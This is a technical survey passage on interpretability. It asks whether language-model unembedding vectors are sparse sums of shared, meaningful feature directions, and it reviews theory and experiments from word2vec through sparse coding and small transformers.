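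Many other arrangements are possible. Each token could have a category direction plus a nearly separate direction of its own. "Cat" and "dog" would then share an animal direction, but the dictionary would still be larger than the vocabulary. Tokens could also share directions that have no meaning.

The forum post *neural networks learn bloom filters* describes a toy network of that last kind. Its input is a random set of tokens, and it has to give those tokens equal probability and all others none. The vocabulary is much larger than the network's width, and the tokens have no properties in common because the sets are random. After training, each token had a random-looking pattern of "on" positions across the hidden units. A token's logit depended on how many of its "on" positions were also on in the pattern of at least one input token. Occasionally the input tokens' patterns together included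 every "on" position of a token outside the set, and the network gave that token about the same probability as the correct ones.

The design resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that records the members of a set by marking a few positions for each. The post's author considers the explanation of the network incomplete and has no evidence that language models work this way. But the example supports part of the argument for sharing, since a network with fewer dimensions than tokens learned to reuse them for many tokens. It also shows that shared dimensions need not be meaningful, since no position in these patterns corresponds to a property such as "plural".

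### What width does limit

We can put a model's logits in a table with one row per context and one column per token. This table is the product of the hidden states and the unembeddings, so its rank is at most d, the hidden dimension, and every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one.

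*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) uses this to show that if the true log-probabilities of a language form a table of rank greater than d + 1, a model of width d must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are. On the circle, for example, the two most probable tokens are always neighbours, so no hidden state can split the probability between two tokens on opposite sides.

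The number of dimensions also limits how a model can rank tokens. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows that a model with two dimensions can rank four tokens in only 12 of the 24 possible orders. Some tokens may be *unargmaxable*, meaning that no hidden state ranks them first.

Sharing directions can prevent a token from ever being the most probable. In the toy model, the unembedding of "cat" is (2, 0, 0) and that of "cats" is (2, 0, 1). The word "sheep" can be singular or plural, so we might give it half of the plural direction, which makes its unembedding (2, 0, 0.5). Its logit is then always the average of the logits of "cat" and "cats", so it can never be higher than both. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves more generally that if a token's unembedding is inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest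 convex shape that contains them all), the token can never be more probable than every token on the hull. Distinct unembeddings of equal length avoid the problem, because no point on a sphere lies inside the convex hull of other points on it.

Unargmaxable tokens are rare in practice. Grivas and colleagues found them in 13 of the 143 translation models they tested and in none of the 7 language models. Most of the affected tokens were infrequent and noisy. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how API users without access to a model's weights can recover the space of its possible outputs and identify tokens that it can never rank first.

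A model may also fail to learn predictions that its width allows. Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about two billion parameters and the same hidden layers, but limited the rank of the output matrix to values between 32 and 4,096. The rank-32 model reached its final loss after 11 billion training tokens, and the rank-4,096 model matched that loss after 700 million. On six benchmarks, the rank-4,096 model averaged 50.8% and the rank-32 model averaged 42.0%.

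Godey and Artzi also tested an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. By the circle argument, a model of width 576 can represent this language with a vocabulary of any size. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, and at the largest size no learning rate they tried worked well. They attribute these results to the training signal, which starts with one number for each token and passes back through d dimensions. In the trained models they examined, 95% to 99% of the signal's norm was lost in that step.

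Shared directions might be easier to learn through such a narrow channel, which could be the start of a better argument for sharing. But these experiments measured loss and accuracy, not whether the unembeddings shared directions. The limit on rank also gives no reason to expect sparse sums, because the rows of a rank-d matrix can be either sparse or dense combinations of d directions.

### The Invariant Subspace theorem

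The final step of the proof uses the paper's main result, the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem. The theorem applies to what Saurez and colleagues call communicable features, which are properties that occur in more than one context and whose value can be read from some weighted sum of the logits. Since every logit is a dot product with h, the weighted sum is also a dot product, w_f · h, for some fixed vector w_f. The theorem states that the part of h relevant to the feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

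To prove this, they observe that two hidden states with the same value of w_f · h can differ only in directions perpendicular to w_f. They then claim that there is only one way to split h into a relevant part and an irrelevant part perpendicular to w_f, but there are many. If w_f is (1, 0) and h is (1, 1), the relevant part could be (1, 0), with (0, 1) left over, or (1, 1), with nothing left over.

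We can make the split unique by requiring the relevant part to lie along w_f. The subspace is then the line through w_f, and the theorem means only that a linear readout depends on the projection of h onto the readout's direction. This is true of any vector w_f, including a random one in an untrained network. The weighted sum can be a single logit, in which case w_f is w_t and the "feature" is the token's own score. The theorem therefore holds for a model with 50,000 unrelated unembeddings as well as for one with shared features.

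The only substantive part is the assumption that a meaningful property has a linear readout. This assumption is strong because the definition requires the readout to have exactly the same value in all contexts where the property has the same value. Yet a later corollary allows a feature's strength to vary between contexts that express it.

Saurez and colleagues get from a subspace to a single direction by arguing that K values can be linearly separable only if they are affinely independent. This would limit a plane to three separable values, but a straight line can separate any one of the 50,000 points on the circle from the rest, even though the points are not affinely independent. This error doesn't matter for a yes-or-no feature, where one direction is enough.

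The theorem therefore adds little to the claim about unembeddings. Any vector in W_U is the same in every context, because the matrix doesn't change after training. The claim still needs proof that d_f · h measures the feature f. Correct logits don't prove this, because they require only the sum of the terms to be right, and interference can add contributions from other features to each projection. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for hidden states. Even if a hidden state is a linear mixture of concepts, recovering the concepts under superposition requires sparse nonlinear inference, so a dot product may not be enough.

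Saurez and colleagues also appeal to the transformer's architecture, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that this additive structure is weaker than linearity, and that the running total isn't linear in anything that would help researchers much. The unembeddings make the logits linear in the hidden state h, but h isn't linear in the text, and the earlier layers can map contexts to h in very complicated ways.

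### What the experiments tested

The theorem is nearly empty, but its assumption could be true of real models, and the paper's experiments bear on whether it is. Most of them use the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. They test whether a class name such as "France" produces a vector similar to the ones produced by sentences that describe the class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

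In Llama 3 8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the vector for each class name with the average vectors for sentences about that class and about other classes. The name's vector was more similar to the average for its own class in 91.5% of heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 86.0% for cartoon characters and 89.6% for emotions. The main text gives a slightly different range, 89.6% to 98.6%. These percentages measure how many heads showed greater similarity for the same class, but not how much greater it was.

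They then used the class names as classifiers in eight tasks, without any training. They subtracted the average of the class vectors from each class vector and assigned every sentence to the class with the largest projection. The table shows the accuracy of the best single head for each task, next to Llama 3's accuracy when it scores the class names as continuations of the text.

| Task | Classes | Llama 3 8B, best head | Llama 3 8B, text output | GPT-2 Small, best head |
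|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6 | 84.2% | 99.7% | 25.4% |
| Countries | 5 | 83.0% | 79.5% | 37.6% |
| Cartoon characters | 6 | 54.5% | 42.0% | 20.8% |
| Authors | 6 | 63.0% | 68.8% | 20.1% |
| Languages | 6 | 89.1% | 94.0% | 88.1% |
| Emotions | 6 | 52.4% | 68.4% | 17.4% |
| Fruits | 4 | 59.4% | 49.0% | 33.9% |
| Companies | 4 | 80.3% | 88.5% | 29.1% |

Reporting the best head inflates the scores, because Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads to choose from. If every head guessed at random on 300 sentences in six classes, the best would get about 24% right. The Llama results are far above this, so some heads represent class names and descriptions similarly.

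GPT-2 Small, however, has 144 heads, and if they all guessed at random, the best would score about 22%. Its scores for animals, cartoon characters, authors and emotions are all close to that or below it. Saurez and colleagues describe performance as consistent across the four models they tested, but GPT-2 Small meets all their assumptions, so an effect of the architecture should appear there too.

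They also trained SAEs on head outputs for the descriptive sentences only. Of the 32 SAE features most active for a class name, between 15 (mammals) and 25 (reptiles) were also among the 32 most frequent for sentences about that class. Features that respond to animals in general would appear in both lists, so it would help to know the overlap for mismatched classes, such as the word "fish" and sentences about birds.

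In the experiment most closely related to the readout, Saurez and colleagues replaced the usual linear output layer of a two-layer transformer with a small nonlinear network and trained the model on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. The linear classifier also succeeded in some runs, where the model arranged its embeddings in a circle, a solution known from earlier work on modular arithmetic.

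This is good evidence that a nonlinear readout allows hidden states that a linear one couldn't use. If a model with a linear output layer is 95% accurate, its answers must be linearly readable with 95% accuracy, because the output layer is itself a linear classifier. Neither point shows whether the rows of that layer are sparse sums of shared directions, and a task with 97 possible answers is a poor test of how a model handles a vocabulary of 50,000.

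None of the experiments decomposes W_U. Saurez and colleagues write that "dog" and "cat" share a component along a mammal direction, but they don't look for one in the two unembeddings.

### Sharing by design and sharing by necessity

Researchers have built working models whose embeddings share directions. In *Anchor & Transform*, Liang, Zaheer and colleagues (2020) train a small set of anchor vectors and a sparse matrix of coefficients, so that each item's embedding is a sparse weighted sum of anchors. In tests on text classification, language modelling and film recommendation, the method performed better than existing compression methods with fewer parameters, and compressed the embeddings by up to 40 times.

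This shows that a language model can work well when its tokens share directions, but not that ordinary training leads to sharing. Liang and colleagues build the sharing into the design and interpret their algorithm as a prior that encourages sparsity. In a standard unembedding matrix, by contrast, each row can take any value. The method's success is still a reason to look for shared directions in ordinary models, because it makes it less likely that sharing is too restrictive for language.

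A stronger argument that sharing is necessary would have to begin with language instead of width. Suppose the ideal logits are themselves sums over shared attributes, so that token t should get the score Σ a(t,f) s(c,f) in context c. Here s(c,f) is how strongly the context calls for attribute f, and only a few of the a(t,f) are non-zero for each token. Let A be the matrix of the a(t,f), S the matrix of the s(c,f) and H the matrix whose rows are the model's hidden states. A model that matches the ideal logits exactly has

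H W_Uᵀ = S Aᵀ

If the hidden states vary in all d dimensions, we can solve this for the unembeddings:

W_U = A Mᵀ, where M = (HᵀH)⁻¹ HᵀS

Row t of this equation is w_t = Σ a(t,f) m_f, where m_f is column f of M. The unembeddings are therefore sparse sums of shared directions, with the same coefficients as the attributes of the language. If the model matches only the probabilities, the unembeddings may also include one extra vector common to all tokens, which does not change the predictions.

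Width plays a small part in this argument. A narrow model is more likely to use all its dimensions, whereas in a very wide model the unembeddings could contain anything in dimensions where the hidden states have no component. The sparsity and the meaning both come from the assumption about language.

The argument also requires an exact match, which is possible only if the ideal logits have rank d or less, or d + 1 or less if only the probabilities have to match. If language has many more independent attributes than the model has dimensions, the rank is too high, so the argument doesn't cover superposition. When the model can only approximate the logits, the best approximation keeps the patterns that matter most across tokens and contexts, which is a reason to expect some sharing. But if we measure the squared error in the logits, the best rank-d approximation comes from singular value decomposition,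 which generally gives dense sums. For the sums to be sparse, something in the text or the training process has to favour sparsity.

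## Does training on next-token prediction produce shared feature directions?

If the ideal logits are sums over attributes of each token, a model that matches them has unembeddings that are sums of the same kind. Whether ordinary training produces such unembeddings therefore depends on which logits minimize the training loss and whether the statistics of text have this additive form. Much of the theory comes from work on word vectors that predates the transformer.

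### From word counts to log-probabilities

The program word2vec, released in 2013, learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. In the version theorists have studied most, the model learns to distinguish pairs of words that occur near each other in real text from random pairs, with q random pairs for every real one. If the dot product of one word's own vector and the other's context vector is x, the model gives the pair odds of e^x to 1 of being real.

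Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out the best value of x for each pair. A real pair turns up in proportion to P(w,c), the probability that the two words occur together, and a random pair in proportion to q·P(w)·P(c). The true odds are the ratio of the two, and the best dot product is the logarithm of that ratio:

w · c = log [P(w,c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log q

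The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the pair. It is positive for words that occur together more often than they would by chance. If "cat" and "purr" occur together twenty times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is about 3. The two sets of vectors are factors of the table of PMI values, although training never builds that table.

Levy and Goldberg show that noise-contrastive estimation, a similar training method, factorises log P(w|c) − log q, which brings it very close to a language model. A language model's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the true ones, so its ideal logits are log-probabilities, up to a constant for each context:

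w_t · h_c = log P(t|c) + b_c

where h_c is the hidden state for context c and b_c can be any number. W_U is therefore one factor of the table of log-probabilities, and the hidden states are the other. This holds for any network that ends in a linear output layer and softmax.

With too few dimensions, a model can only approximate this ideal. On a Wikipedia corpus with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec with q = 1 ended 31.4% away from the best possible value of its objective at 100 dimensions and 7.4% away at 1,000.

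Zero counts are a deeper problem, because many pairs of words never occur together and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The problem is worse for a language model, because nearly every long context occurs only once in the training data. The counts then give one token a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0. A theory has to assume either that the model learns smooth probabilities underlying the counts, or that training keeps pushing down the logits of tokens that never followed a given context, and the two assumptions lead to different geometry.

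### Two attributes and four words

The simplest case with smooth probabilities has four words, "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs", which differ in two attributes, animal and number. Suppose that after some text, the next word is four times as likely to refer to dogs as to cats and, independently, nine times as likely to be plural as singular. Each word's probability is then the product of the probabilities of its two attributes, so "dogs" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

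| Word | Dog attribute | Plural attribute | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −1 | −1 | 2% | −3.91 |
| cats | −1 | +1 | 18% | −1.71 |
| dog | +1 | −1 | 8% | −2.53 |
| dogs | +1 | +1 | 72% | −0.33 |

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

log P(t|c) = b(c) + a_dog(t) · s_dog(c) + a_plural(t) · s_plural(c)

Here b is −2.12, s_dog is half the logarithm of 4, or 0.69, and s_plural is half the logarithm of 9, or 1.10. For "dogs" the sum is −2.12 + 0.69 + 1.10 = −0.33. Another text would change b and the two strengths, but not the coefficients of +1 and −1, which depend only on the word.

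Over all contexts, the plural term is a list of strengths, one for each context, multiplied by a list of coefficients, one for each word. That is a table of rank one, and every further attribute adds one more. A model can match the probabilities with

w_t = a_dog(t) d_dog + a_plural(t) d_plural

provided that the hidden state has projections s_dog and s_plural on the two directions in every context. If the model has two dimensions and its hidden states vary in both, every exact solution has this form, apart from a vector common to all four words. "Cats" minus "cat" then equals "dogs" minus "dog", and both are twice the plural direction.

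After "it's raining cats and", a good model might give "dogs" a probability of 97% and "dog", "cat" and "cats" 1% each. The plural is then 97 times as likely as the singular for dogs, but no more likely for cats. The dog and plural terms can't produce this difference on their own, so we need a third term whose coefficient is the product of theirs: +1 for "cat" and "dogs", and −1 for "cats" and "dog". In this context, all three terms have a strength of 1.14.

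With that third term, the formula can match any four probabilities, so four words can illustrate the claim but can't test it. With n attributes and a word for every combination, assuming independence leaves only n of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible terms. The assumption becomes stronger as the number of words per attribute grows.

### Are the coefficients sparse?

Every word in the example has a non-zero coefficient on every attribute, so the directions are shared but the sums are dense. We can change this by recoding. If x is 1 for a word that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't, then a = 2x − 1, and

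w_t = Σ 2x(t,f) d_f − Σ d_f

The last sum is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it. Each token's remaining sum includes only the attributes it has. This makes the sums sparse if most attributes, like "canine", are off for most tokens. It helps much less with an attribute that splits the vocabulary in half. If Ministral's 131,072 tokens were all the combinations of 17 yes-or-no attributes, the average token would have 8.5 of them, whichever value of each attribute we called "on".

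Sparsity doesn't guarantee the right directions either. In the four-word example, we could replace the dog and plural directions with their sum and their difference. "Dogs" is then the first new direction and "cat" is its negative, while "dog" is the second and "cats" is its negative. Each word needs only one direction, but neither direction means anything. Both dictionaries average one direction per word, so we can't use average sparsity to choose between them. The choice of basis adds to the difficulty, because the predictions don't determine the basis of W_U, but an SAE's squared error depends on it.

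The derivation has a more encouraging consequence for models with fewer dimensions than attributes. The best approximation in squared error gives dense sums over d directions, but the same unembeddings may also be sparse sums over a larger dictionary. Think of each token's ideal logits as one long vector, with an entry for every context. If that vector is a sum of a few attribute vectors, projecting it onto d dimensions gives the same sum of the projected attribute vectors:

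w_t = Σ a(t,f) d_f, where d_f is the projection of attribute f

The coefficients survive unchanged, even if there are 16,000 attributes and 4,096 dimensions. What the projection loses shows up as errors in the logits.

This works because squared error leads to the same projection for every token. A language model's training loss weights errors differently for each combination of token and context, so the best projection can vary between tokens, and the directions would vary with it. At least for squared error, a narrow model trained on a language with sparse attributes gets sparse shared directions.

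### Attributes in the statistics of words

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that attributes are independent and tests some of the consequences of this assumption. In its model, each word is a list of n binary attributes, such as feminine/masculine and royal/not royal, and every combination exists as a word. Each attribute independently influences which words occur near each other, so the ratio P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)) is a product with one factor for each attribute.

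The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI, and its table has a rank of at most n + 1. Vectors built from the PMI solve analogies exactly, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is "queen", however strong or weak each attribute is. The table of the ratio itself has further components that stand for products of two or more attributes, and these spoil the analogies as vectors built from it get more dimensions.

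Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies, such as "hand" to "hands" and "rat" to "rats". Vectors built from the logarithm of the ratio were more accurate than vectors built from the raw ratio, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimension.

The structure also survives missing data and noise, because an attribute's effects add up over the whole vocabulary while independent errors in the entries partly cancel. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the words, and with them more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest. Analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions. On Wikipedia, they also erased the entries for the pairs that defined an analogy, such as a noun and its plural, and accuracy hardly fell. So "cats" and "cat" need not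 occur together for their difference to match that of "dogs" and "dog", because each word's relations to thousands of others are enough to produce the match.

Earlier explanations needed stronger conditions. For example, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) assumes that the vectors exactly reconstruct the table of words and contexts, then shows what must be equal across word pairs for an analogy to hold.

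The theory of Korchinski and colleagues gives shared, meaningful directions, but they are not sparse, because every word has a coefficient of +1 or −1 on every attribute. "Table", for example, must count as either masculine or feminine. The theory also doesn't involve superposition, since the number of attributes, n, is smaller than the number of dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues point out that real vocabularies differ from the model in other ways too, since "bank" has several meanings and some attributes apply only to words that already have another attribute.

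The analogy test is also more lenient than the claim about unembeddings. It counts an answer as right if the correct word is the nearest one in the vocabulary, which can happen when the two differences are only roughly equal.

### Latent concepts and gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) presents a theory for language models, which predict tokens from texts rather than from single nearby words. The theory assumes a set of yes-or-no concepts, with a separate token for each combination of values. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

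Their first result concerns contexts that leave a concept open, such as whether the next word is male or female. If the model gives the same odds of male to female in all of these contexts, then "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman" once we project both differences onto the span of the contexts' hidden states.

This result is limited because the projection discards the part of the difference that matters when a text requires one gender. If the two values are equally common, the log-odds are zero, so the projected differences are zero too. Jiang and colleagues call the condition of matching odds stringent, and they use gradient descent to get a result that doesn't need that condition.

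In Jiang and colleagues' model, "king" and "man" have probability zero in a context that settles gender as female. Training therefore keeps widening the logit gaps between "queen" and "king" and between "woman" and "man". Jiang and colleagues analyze this part of the training in isolation, with one fixed hidden state for each value of the concept. They prove that under gradient descent, the differences between the unembeddings in each pair end up pointing the same way. If the hidden states are trained as well, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two hidden states also lines up with this direction.

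The simplification makes it much easier for the difference vectors to agree, since each can move independently and all receive the same training signal. In a full model, "queen" belongs to many pairs at once, so moving its unembedding to widen the gap in one pair also changes the difference vectors for the others.

Parallel differences are nevertheless close to what the claim requires. The unembeddings of four tokens that cover both values of two concepts form a four-sided figure. If its opposite sides are parallel and the two concept directions differ, it is a parallelogram, so its opposite sides are also equally long. If every combination of concepts has a token, each unembedding is then a common vector plus one fixed direction for each concept the token has. If some combinations have no token, this argument doesn't hold, and parallel differences can have different lengths.

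Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with three to seven concepts and an equal number of dimensions. For a given concept, the differences between unembeddings had an average cosine similarity between 0.972 and 0.997. They also report reasonable alignment with fewer dimensions than concepts. In Llama 2, the differences were more similar within a concept than between concepts, but much less so than in the simulations.

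In another test, they averaged the differences between Llama-2-7B's hidden states for French and Spanish sentences with the same meaning. Among 27 concepts defined by token pairs, the French–Spanish concept was one of those whose unembedding differences aligned best with this average. This is modest evidence that the model uses the shared direction, because changing the language of the text moved the hidden state in a direction that W_U maps to a change of language.

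Like the previous theory, this theory gives shared directions without sparsity, because every token has a value for every concept. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) drops the restriction to binary concepts, which matters for sparsity, as an experiment with transformers will show.

### Which directions training finds first

Neither theory covers the order in which directions appear, or which ones a model learns when it can't fit them all. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solve both problems for a simplified word2vec. They replace its loss with an approximation that is accurate for short vectors, use one matrix W for both roles of a word, and choose weights that make errors on all word pairs count equally. Training then amounts to making WWᵀ as close as possible, in squared error, to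 a table with the entries

(P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

An entry is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and −2 for words that never occur together, for which PMI would be negative infinity.

The best solution uses the d eigenvectors of this table with the largest eigenvalues. Only the dot products between words affect the loss, so the whole set of vectors can be rotated freely, but its lengths and angles are fixed. If training starts from very small vectors, the directions grow one after another. A direction with eigenvalue λ and starting variance v takes a time of about

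(1/λ) · log(λ/v)

With a starting variance of one millionth, a direction with an eigenvalue of 10 takes about 1.6 units of time to appear, and one with an eigenvalue of 5 takes about 3.1. Directions keep appearing, from largest eigenvalue to smallest, until the model has no dimensions left.

Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Its learning curve, directions and benchmark scores were close to word2vec's, and each of the top directions corresponded to a recognisable topic.

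This is a theory of dense low-rank structure. Every word can have a nonzero coefficient on every eigenvector, and there are never more than d eigenvectors. By the projection argument, the word vectors could also be sparse sums over a larger dictionary, but only if the table of word statistics is itself made of sparse attributes. Karkada and colleagues don't assume that it is, and nothing in the training favours sparsity.

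The equal weights matter too, because Karkada and colleagues can't say which approximation training finds for general weights, and computing the best one is a hard problem. Word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs, and Levy and Goldberg suspect this is why it beats ordinary singular value decomposition on analogies.

### Tokens that never follow a context

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, treat a token that never follows a context in the training data as having zero probability there. They assume that the model can choose any hidden state for each context, that it has at least as many dimensions as tokens, and that training continues almost indefinitely with a vanishing penalty on large weights. Under these assumptions, the logits grow without limit, by a result from *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024). Their pattern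 eventually depends only on which tokens ever follow each context, not on how often. A context followed by "dog" 99 times and "cat" once therefore produces the same pattern as one followed by each equally often.

The relevant table has a 1 wherever a token follows a context at least once and a 0 elsewhere, with each context's average subtracted. Its singular value decomposition approximately gives the directions and relative lengths of the unembeddings, up to a rotation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each singular direction a concept. They show that directions with larger singular values appear first in training, although the proof replaces the usual loss with squared error.

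For example, one small data set consists of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", each followed by a plant or an animal. The first singular direction separates plants from animals, and the second mostly separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer trained on natural-language data learned the broad classes by epoch 20 and finer ones, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

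In larger datasets, with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories or Wikipedia articles, single directions had no clear meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis then grouped tokens by the signs of their coefficients on the top five to seven directions. Some groups were easy to recognise, including past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. GPT-2's output matrix also produced recognisable groups.

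Five signs divide the vocabulary into up to 32 regions. A region full of past-tense verbs shows that their unembeddings are close together, but it doesn't show that they share a feature direction. For that, the unembeddings of "walked" and "sang" would have to contain the same past-tense component, and those of "walk" and "sing" would have to lack it.

The theory of Korchinski and colleagues helps explain why single directions are hard to interpret. In their model, an eigenvector matches an attribute only if no other attribute has the same strength, because when two attributes have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. With thousands of attributes, many will have nearly equal strengths, and small irregularities in the data will mix their directions. The topics that Karkada and colleagues could recognise were in the eigenvectors with the very largest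 eigenvalues, where the gaps between eigenvalues are usually largest.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore also arrive at dense low-rank structure. They assume at least as many dimensions as tokens, which also removes the shortage of dimensions that superposition is supposed to overcome. They list the realistic case, with fewer dimensions than tokens, as an open problem.

### Transformers trained on known factors

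None of these theories models the layers below the output matrix. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose structure they knew. Five independent random processes generated the sequences. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols was a single token, which makes 432 possible tokens. The model received only token numbers, which did not indicate that each token combined five symbols.

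To predict the next token, the model has to keep track of the state of each process. It could represent every joint state, using 242 dimensions, or each of the five processes separately, using 10. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance of the hidden states fell to about 10, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Larger models gave similar results, although they had room for the joint representation. When Shai and colleagues changed the data so that the processes were no longer quite separable, the models still learned the separate representation early in training, even though it made their predictions worse, and added dimensions later.

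Shai and colleagues studied hidden states, but we can use the attribute derivation to work out what the unembeddings should look like. If the processes are independent, a token's log-probability is the sum of five terms, one for each of its symbols. The part of its unembedding that affects predictions is then a sum of five directions out of 17, since the five processes have 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 symbols. These sums are sparse because each attribute takes only one of several values. If each process had a hundred symbols, a token would still use five directions, but out of 500.

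A test for this structure should examine the logits as well as W_U. In their main experiments, Shai and colleagues trained transformers with 120 dimensions, of which the hidden states used about 10. They trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights, so much of each unembedding could be left over from its random starting values. A sparse dictionary could then fit W_U badly even if it described the predictions perfectly.

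Separate subspaces for hidden states also don't guarantee shared directions for tokens. In a second experiment, the behaviour of each process depended on the symbols that earlier processes had just produced, and the hidden states still represented the processes in separate subspaces. But because the likelihood of one symbol depends on the others, the log-probability of a token isn't a sum with one term for each symbol. The unembeddings would need directions for combinations of symbols, like the extra term for "it's raining cats and dogs".

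Other recent work suggests that training finds shared structure less reliably than the simulations with independent factors imply. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trains transformers on an artificial task with entities in several categories. The models first learned the facts they had seen, then combinations of facts, and only later analogies between categories, after the embeddings of corresponding entities had lined up. Whether they learned the analogies depended heavily on the data and on settings such as weight decay, and larger models weren't always better at them. A model can therefore fit its training facts before its embeddings share directions across categories, and its embeddings may never share them.

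## What did sparse coding find in word vectors and early language models?

Theory leaves open whether ordinary training produces sparse sums of shared directions, so researchers have to decompose trained vectors to find out. They began in 2015, before transformers existed, with word2vec and GloVe vectors. In 2023 they used much the same method on the token embeddings of small language models.

### Squared error plus a penalty

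The method is *sparse coding*, which Olshausen and Field used in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. It looks for the directions and coefficients that minimise

Σ_t ( ‖w_t − Σ_f α(t,f) d_f‖² + λ Σ_f |α(t,f)| )

Here w_t can be any word or token vector. The first term is the squared length of the residual. The second, an *L1 penalty*, is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, weighted by λ. Penalising the number of non-zero coefficients would match the claim more closely, but that number is hard to minimise because it jumps when a coefficient leaves zero. Unlike an SAE with a fixed k, sparse coding can use more directions for one word than for another.

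The directions also need a limit on their length. Otherwise, we could make every direction ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller, which would leave the fit unchanged and cut the penalty on the coefficients by 90%. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) penalizes long directions. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) gives every direction a length of 1.

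Finding the best directions and coefficients together is hard, so most methods hold one set fixed while they improve the other. Deng and colleagues' version finds the coefficients with a greedy procedure. It picks the direction that has the largest dot product with the vector, sets the coefficient to that dot product minus λ/2, subtracts the direction scaled by this coefficient from the vector, and repeats on the remainder until no dot product exceeds λ/2. A few steps of gradient descent then adjust the directions, and the two stages alternate until the directions and coefficients converge.

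In the toy model, the unembedding of "cats" is (2, 0, 1). With λ = 0.2, the procedure first picks the animal direction with a coefficient of 1.9, then the plural direction with 0.9. It stops there because the remainder is (0.1, 0, 0.1), and no direction's dot product with it exceeds 0.1. The two directions are correct, but the penalty has shrunk each coefficient by 0.1, so their sum doesn't match the unembedding exactly, as it would with coefficients of 2 and 1.

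### Directions that people can recognise

Faruqui and colleagues decomposed four sets of word vectors. For one set, the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, they used a dictionary of 3,000 directions. They tested whether the directions were meaningful with a *word intrusion* task. A judge sees five words, four with the highest coefficients on one direction and one from the bottom half of the ranking, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Three judges averaged 57% accuracy on the axes of the original vectors and 71% on the learned directions.

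The new vectors also raised the average score on seven tasks, most of them text classification, from 71.0 to 75.2. A binary version, which records only whether a word has a direction and not how strongly, scored slightly higher than that. For these tasks, knowing which directions a word has was about as informative as also knowing how strongly it has them. Some of the gain may come from the vectors' length, since the classifiers had at least ten times as many inputs.

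These vectors are sparse only relative to the size of the dictionary. For GloVe, 91% of the coefficients are zero, which leaves about 270 non-zero coefficients per word, while any 300 independent directions would reproduce a 300-dimensional vector exactly. In another set, the average word has about 67 non-zero coefficients, although its original vector has only 48 numbers. The test is evidence of meaning, but the number of non-zero coefficients per word (k) is far from small compared with the dimension of the original vectors (d).

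*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi et al., 2017) replaced sparse coding with an autoencoder, making it a forerunner of today's SAEs. The autoencoder has 1,000 hidden units with activations between 0 and 1. One penalty applies when a unit's average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15, and another pushes each activation towards 0 or 1. If every unit averaged 0.15, an average word would have about 150 fully active units. Adding noise to the input during training made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

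They ran word intrusion with crowd workers on 300 randomly chosen directions for each method, and took the majority answer of three workers.

| Word vectors | Original axes | Sparse coding (Faruqui and colleagues' method) | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Faruqui and colleagues' method did far worse here than in their own test, which examined only the 25 directions with the highest variance in each set, whereas a random sample includes the obscure ones. The comparison also slightly favoured SPINE, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned it on an automatic measure of how well a direction's top words belong together, while the older method's settings came from a word-similarity task.

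The original axes scored barely above guessing, but they are a weak control, because training on dot products gives the axes no particular meaning.

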